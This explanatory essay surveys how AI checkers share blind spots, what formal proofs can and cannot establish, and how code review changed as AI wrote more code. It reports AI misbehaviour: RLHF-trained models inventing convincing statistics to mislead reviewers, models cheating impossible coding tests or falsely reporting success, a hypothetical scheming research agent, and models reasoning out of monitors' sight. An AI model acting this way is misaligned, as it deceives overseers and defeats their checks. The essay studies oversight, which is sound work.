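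A reviewer of the 2023 essay replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client could still benefit by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal. The reviewer also worried that a reckless lab would ask its AI for advice and follow reckless suggestions.

Both sides agree that progress in alignment research is hard to recognise. Leike admits in a 2022 essay that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the field has no "recognition function" to distinguish progress from noise, so more money would produce mostly noise. Leike proposes concentrating on problems where researchers can measure improvement, and making developers prove that each new system is safe enough. That seems reasonable while good measures exist, but it gives a lab little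 guidance on the conceptual judgements that it can't measure.

In 2024, Wentworth still saw a significant chance that AI would successfully do most alignment work. The 2023 essay advises people who hope to delegate the research to learn as much of it as they can first. A client who understands part of the subject will still miss some problems, but will usually catch more than one who understands none of it.

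## Which errors survive when AI both does and checks the work?

A client who can't catch every problem herself can bring in more checkers, but a second checker helps only by catching flaws the first one missed. Two AI systems may well miss the same flaws, in which case their errors are *correlated*.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of all flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss p × p of them. If the misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

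p² + r × p(1 − p)

The correlation between two checkers' misses, r, is 0 when they miss flaws independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same flaws. If each misses 10% of flaws, together they miss 1% when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of extra flaws the second checker catches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for checkers with different miss rates:

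p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A less similar checker isn't always better. If a team replaces the second checker with one that misses 30% of flaws but has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first, the pair misses 5.7% of them, slightly more than before.

### A floor that more checkers can't lower

Suppose 3% of all flaws are of a type that no existing model can detect. Each checker still misses 10% of all flaws, including these, and the checkers' other misses are independent.

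| Number of checkers | Flaws all of them miss, no shared blind spot | Flaws all of them miss, 3% invisible to every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 10 | Practically none | 3% |

The second checker still helps a great deal, but after the third the team is paying for almost nothing.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) counted the questions that every one of 67 models got wrong. These questions set a floor on the error rate of any method that votes or chooses the best model for each question. There was a floor for open-ended mathematics and code, but almost none for multiple-choice questions, where some model usually picks the right option. Correlations between pairs of models understated the floor by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so a lab that measures only pairwise correlations could expect too much from a large panel.

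### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering MMLU exam questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

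Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement among accurate models may be due to mistakes in the answer key, since they would tend to agree on a right answer that was marked wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues worry that as mistakes get harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers become more likely to miss the same mistakes.

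The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses when the right choice was known. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last two columns of the table come from putting the measured averages into the formula.

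| Judges | Wrong on average | Correlation of errors | Both of a pair wrong | Share of one judge's errors the other gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 40% |

The judges' growing similarity has made a second opinion less valuable, but it hasn't made AI checking worse overall, because the stronger judges are much less likely to be wrong together. If the stronger judges' errors were independent, each would correctly judge about 92% of the cases another got wrong.

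Correlation also limits what a panel can add. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an endless supply of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

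Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. That explanation fits legal questions less well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, yet their majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

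Correlations between models vary a lot by task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 questions. A lab therefore has to measure how independent two models are on the kind of work they will check.

### Judges that favour similar models

Correlated errors can also distort scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. Underrating may matter more when overseeing a system more capable than the judge.

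*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere. A lab that uses a different model as the judge may still get biased scores. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 other models without seeing the correct answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, similarity was still linked to higher scores for all nine judges, though the link was weaker for larger judges.

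The accuracy adjustment matters because a judge may prefer its own family's work when that work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simply comparing scores can confuse bias with real differences in quality, and that tasks with checkable answers help to separate the two. Later research still finds self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in models that judge text about images, and it extended to most pairings within one model family. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports that other recent work found that the bias persists when judges follow an objective checklist, and that using several judges reduces but doesn't eliminate it.

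### Does a different model family help?

Choosing a checker from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether simple claims were true. They trained *probes*, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

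By the formula, a modest drop in correlation lowers the share of false claims that a pair accepts by about one percentage point here, while that share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Accuracy explained much more of that range than model family did, so a team that picks its second checker by company alone is choosing by the less important factor.

Looking inside the models didn't make the checks more independent either, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. The probes accepted fewer false claims together, but only because they were more accurate.

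In a small experiment on longer work, adding a reviewer from a different model caught more errors, though perhaps only because that model was a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of them, while one fresh review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

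The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors. Given what each review found alone, the pair would have missed about 54 if the two reviews were independent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between their misses. Song acknowledges several weaknesses, including that nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand and that it may have given English-language reviews too little credit because the answer key was in Korean.

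Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one, and graded the results with tests the agents couldn't see. All ten models then reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of which were wrong. Seven reviewers, including every Claude model, were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

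An agent had already submitted each wrong piece of code as finished, usually after running its own tests, so most of the mistakes that a model easily notices were gone before the reviewers saw it. This may explain the contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic, where AI reviewers find many real bugs. Some of the remaining mistakes may also have been impossible to spot, because AI models wrote the instructions for each request and no human has yet reviewed whether those instructions were complete.

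### What approval leaves behind

Training on human approval filters errors similarly. Suppose 10% of a model's work has a flaw that reviewers would notice and another 2% has a flaw they would miss. Training then removes nine-tenths of the noticeable flaws and none of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Work with a flaw reviewers notice | 10% | 1% |
| Work with a flaw reviewers miss | 2% | 2% |
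| Detection rate | 83% | 33% |

The work has improved and the reviewers are as good as before, but they now catch a third of the flawed work, down from five-sixths. Because they see so few flaws, they have reason to trust the model more.

Training can also increase the number of flaws that reviewers miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the questions, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, with the passage in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

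The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked programs.

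| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

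The trained models had become better at making wrong work look right. They invented statistics that people found convincing and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied more on testing, and the programs tended to pass their simple tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test its reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the reviewer could easily see its mistake.

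When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, wrong answers misled people far less often and accuracy improved. The problem therefore came from the gap between what the reward measured and what was true. But these were small models, and rewarding a program for passing two easy tests makes that gap unusually large. Reviewers also had little time and no AI assistant. An assistant might have caught some of the errors, although Wen and colleagues point out that few studies had tested assistants on errors that readily mislead people. If an AI judge provides the reward, training should favour errors the judge misses, and another model with similar blind spots would probably miss them too.

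Newer models also sometimes present failed work as a success. Bowkis and colleagues cite evaluations using impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The evaluators could catch every false report because they knew the tasks were impossible, so these figures don't show how often people would have believed the models.

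### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a lab uses AI to research whether the next AI is safe. Many tasks in that research are hard to supervise, so training the AI on people's verdicts can teach it to make the same mistakes people make, which later human review won't catch.

An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. If agents also design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure could affect all the research that uses it.

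The paper also gives an example in which an AI produces ten papers. Each presents sound evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose a lab initially sees a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would bring the risk down to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading all ten, the lab still sees a 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the risk is still 50%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is about 50 times higher. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 5%. The chance that the shared theory is wrong limits how far more papers can reduce the risk, just as a shared blind spot limits how much adding checkers can help.

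A lab can discount papers that obviously use the same method, but some connections are hard to see, and new ones can appear as models change. For example, many results might depend on the model being unable to interfere with its own training, and they would all fail once a model learned to interfere. The lab could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice.

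Scientists usually correct shared mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake put nobody in danger, but a lab that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the error, and may not get a chance to correct it.

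Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents aren't scheming because they want to show that honest mistakes could be enough. A scheming agent could choose the errors its reviewers were most likely to miss, which would make matters worse.

### Human researchers share biases too

The aether is also an example of a whole field of people being wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problems but argue that they will be worse in AI research. They give reasoning and examples for this but don't directly compare human and AI safety research.

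Evidence from other tasks suggests they are right about correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli found 5.8 effective votes among the human annotators, compared with 2.2 among the models. But Kohli's comparison favours people, because the majority human answer counted as correct, even if it reflected a bias that most of them shared. The forecasting comparison doesn't have this problem, since events determined which forecasts were right.

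Human reviewers may therefore add something to a panel of AI checkers even if they are individually less accurate. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar effect among models. Adding five weak open-weight judges to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok still did better by themselves, at 93.3%, so a lab shouldn't give weaker judges equal votes just because they are different. It might do better to have someone check the cases where the weaker judges disagree with the rest. Training AI on human approval works against the advantage of adding human reviewers, because it leaves the errors that people miss.

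### Searching for shared errors

Contradictions can expose some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and a person can see this without knowing which claim is true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. The method can't detect a shared error that is consistent, such as when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model trained to be consistent would therefore pass this check more easily without necessarily being right more often.

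Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide errors throughout a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review. Planted errors are usually limited to those people think of, and an AI might partly overcome this by hiding others. But if it came from the same model family as the AI helping the other team, it might overlook the same kinds of error.

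They also suggest testing people and AI on questions that they find hard but someone else can answer. One test would be a version of Bowman's sandwiching experiments in which the evidence overlaps in complicated ways. Agents could also take over the notes and code of a finished research project whose results came out too late to be in their training data. Researchers could then see whether an agent combines the evidence correctly or counts the same assumption several times. These tests would measure a skill that nobody measures well now, but they wouldn't cover questions on which the experts themselves share a mistake.

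Giving checkers different evidence may help more than choosing different checkers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that voted after reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. For a safety assessment, this would mean looking for experiments that don't rely on the same theory before asking another model to reread the existing ones.

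Cuadron and Gupta also found that outside information helped. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. Agents then completed 59% of the chains instead of 51%, and repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests. Naming the failed tests helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times. But the message came from tests that the original human developers had written for features they had already built, and a lab deciding whether a new model is safe has no such set of answers to check against.

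## When can a result be trusted without being understood?

Some results are easy to check without a prepared set of answers. A reviewer can be sure such a result is right without knowing how the AI found it or why it works.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about rules that turn one point into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying its coordinates. A number called the Jacobian determinant, calculated for each point, shows whether the rule is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the whole rule is reversible.

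In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao gives the rule that disproves this in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it turns all of these points into (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Someone who sees only the result can't tell which point it came from, so the rule isn't reversible. The third coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point. Computing the other coordinates takes a few more lines of arithmetic, and computing the determinant takes some algebra.

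The formula looks to Tao like a "massive miracle" because more than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel. Tao's post reconstructs it from a simpler idea. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, so three starting points lead to the same result. Tao still lacked a fully satisfying explanation for one step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula but not their coefficients.

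None of this affects whether the counterexample is correct. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer check dated July 20, the day of the announcement and the day before Tao's post. But knowing that a result is true is less useful than knowing why. An explanation might help mathematicians with the two-dimensional version of the conjecture, which was still open when Tao wrote, but the check does not.

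### How a proof assistant works

Few results come with such a short calculation. For longer arguments, people can use a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used example. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even could go like this:

1. Each even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2m and 2n.
2. Their sum is 2m + 2n.
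3. This equals 2(m + n).
4. The sum is therefore twice a whole number, so it is even.

Every step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. If an AI wrote 2mn in the third step, Lean would reject the proof, because no rule allows that step. A small program within Lean, called the *kernel*, makes this decision and works the same way whoever wrote the proof.

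Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the attempt and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

For claims like these, the proof assistant removes the need to check each AI checker with another. Its kernel doesn't judge plausibility, people can inspect it, and programmers can write other checkers to compare with it. A dishonest AI is also much less of a problem, because its intentions don't change which steps follow from the rules.

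People have accepted results on this basis before. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map, but their proof relied on computer calculations. In 2005, Georges Gonthier wrote a version of the proof, about 60,000 lines long, that a proof assistant could check, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

### A proof nobody needs to read

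In August 2026, Claude wrote a machine-checked proof more than 200 times as long, of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic, reviewers had spent two months on an earlier version before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

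Dozens of Claude agents produced the 13-million-line formal proof in 11 days. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would need about 450 days to finish it.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote and proved 29,511 theorems on the way to it. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones. This saved effort, but confidence in the final result doesn't depend on it. Even if an agent had given an intermediate concept a misleading name or an odd definition, the theorem would still follow as long as every step obeyed Lean's rules. People need to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which here are whole numbers,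 addition and powers.

They also need to know that the file contains what it seems to. A Lean file can compile with a placeholder in place of part of the proof, or with an extra axiom that assumes the hard part. *Updates* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other tools to compare the finished proof with them. Anthropic's team similarly confirmed that the proof had no placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Two external checkers also accepted the proof, which matters because people now worry that an AI could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, as *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes.

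Anthropic still wants human-readable explanations alongside formal proofs. The team that produced this proof might fail a comprehension audit on its details, but that wouldn't be a reason to doubt the theorem.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

The same approach can establish facts about software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Developers already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal requirements, which Claude then proved for every input up to 64 MB. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, and the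 work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

This increases real oversight capacity, because nobody could have read all that code closely enough to rule out a crash, and the conclusion doesn't rest on trusting Claude. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specific ways of running the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. If the model differs from the real machine, the guarantee may not hold. Keles adds that proving facts about the compiled program at least removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip.

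A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, someone has to make the rules explicit.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A *specification* is the precise statement of what a program must do or a proof must show. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), someone wants a program that returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 provably meets this specification, even though the correct answer for the list [5, 3, 7] is 7.

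One sensible requirement isn't enough to fix this. The table assumes non-empty lists of whole numbers, none of them negative.

| Specification | A program that provably meets it | Result for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Add up all the numbers | 15 |
| The result is one of the numbers in the list | Return the first number | 5 |
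| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | Return the largest number | 7 |

The last specification captures what the person wanted, but only if the list isn't empty. No program could meet it for an empty list, which has no numbers to return. The proof therefore doesn't show what the program will do if someone later runs it on an empty list. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes.

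A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the specification means what she intended, what it assumes and what it leaves out. A proof checker can't answer these questions, and an AI may get them wrong. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), an AI-written specification required a number to be less than a certain total when it could also equal it. A proof based on that specification would have left out valid inputs.

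A proof can't be trusted if its assumptions are impossible, because anything follows from them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5, or 45. The AI added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

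The agent could also prove something about the wrong thing. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a model from the original paper on that method. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

A "verified" program can therefore have had very little proved about it. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an existing method for generating verified code on a set of simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no formal requirement on their output. It had mostly proved things such as that the programs would finish running. Only 1.9% had a requirement tied to a separate specification. That figure is a somewhat unfair measure of the method, because a requirement written directly into a program can be good too, and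 the method didn't ask for separate specifications. When the researchers used their own system, which did require separate specifications, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

### Checking the specification

Reviewing a specification can still save a lot of work if it is much shorter than the program or proof. In the extreme case of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reviewer reads one line instead of 13 million. But a specification for a real system is often long and difficult. Tolmach and Klaus note that experts spent years on the specification for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, before any proof mattered.

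People can test a specification as they test an assistant, with cases whose answers they know. For example, the first specification in the table accepts the wrong result 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. A reviewer who tries this case will see the fault and can fix it. To check a formal model of a program, a team can run both on the same generated inputs and look for differences. Neither test proves that the specification is right, and a team that asks another AI to review it is again relying on an assistant's judgement. Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

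The 2026 successes mostly avoided this problem because people had stated the requirement before the AI began. Mathematicians had long agreed on the wording of both theorems, and developers had written the fuzz tests for their own use. OpenNET mentions another case, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression program follows a published standard.

Announcements tend to leave out such limits. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced an effort to formally verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that computer programs ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for "certain parts" of the system. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list which properties they proved and what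 they had to trust.

### Is there a specification for "safe"?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) sort tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of having a human verify the result. Where both costs are low, AI can do far more work without adding much risk. Where automation is cheap but verification is too expensive, they expect companies to deploy the work anyway, because each company gains from doing so while others bear much of the risk. They present an economic model and do not measure how much work falls into each group. Proof assistants move some tasks from the second group to the first, but only if someone can write down what counts as success.

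Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verifying a property requires having one to verify. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a well-defined job, and a user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula.

Nobody has a formula for whether an AI model is safe. A requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" would need a definition of help that covers every possible conversation. A lab could try to prove something narrower, such as that the software confining a model never opens a connection to the internet. That proof would be valuable, but the model might still do harm through the channels the lab leaves open, including by persuading the people who read its output.

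Research conclusions have the same problem. A proof assistant could confirm the statistics in a safety paper, but not that the test scenario resembles the situations where the model will be used. Formalising the arguments might still help with the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. A faithful formal version of each paper would have to list their shared theory as an assumption, so a reviewer could see that all ten rely on it, though she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

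### Making reasoning easier to check

Where formal proof is out of reach, developers can train an AI to explain its work in a way that is easier for people to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check.

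The method trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in a deceptive role for incorrect solutions that fooled it. Repeating this training made the verifier harder to fool and pushed the helpful role towards solutions the verifier could follow.

People with little time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had used only an AI verifier. But they became less accurate at judging the deceptive ones, much like the people Wen and colleagues studied. The helpful model also gained less accuracy than one trained only to be correct, so a lab using this method may have to give up some performance. The method needs problems with known answers, and we don't yet know whether clearer reasoning about school mathematics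 carries over to a safety assessment.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who review what they write may catch fewer problems.

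### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, once aimed mainly to explain their mechanisms completely, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Neither team is offering reviewers a full account of how a model reaches its answers any time soon.

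Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into words. One approach trains an AI to describe a snapshot of the activity and a second AI to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. A close reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the snapshot, but some of its sentences could still be plausible and wrong.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The original version averaged signals from many places in a text, some of them very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards the noisiest sources and filters out spurious words. In tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

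Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors that watch its models in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still help a reviewer decide where to look. If a readout suggests that a model represents the scenario as a test, researchers can make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The evidence then comes from the experiment rather than the readout. A readout with no sign of trouble is weak evidence until researchers know how often the tool misses hidden goals they deliberately trained into a model.

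## What has happened to code review since AI began writing most of the code?

Few software teams can prove their code is correct, so most still rely on code review. Teams keep a dated record of every change, approval and comment, so researchers can measure how human review changed once AI began writing most of the code.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed account, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI tools. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's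 label for AI-written work.

Monthly pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 36 while those colleagues went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI would be a 1.5-fold increase. The main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The true figure could be quite different, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

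This careful design measures only output. Everyone got automated reviewers at about the same time, so the figures on review have no comparison group and are simple before-and-after comparisons.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | 2.0 times as many |
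| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares of commented and unreviewed pull requests still held in early 2025, about 39 of those 100 had a reviewer's comment and about 11 had no human review. In April 2026, about 65 of the 310 had a reviewer's comment and about 99 had no human review. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

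People didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were as likely as the rest to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

The wait for a thorough review never returned to its earlier length. Before output rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by giving a smaller share of its changes a thorough review, and it eventually accepted some with AI review and automatic approval.

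### Mixed signs in open source

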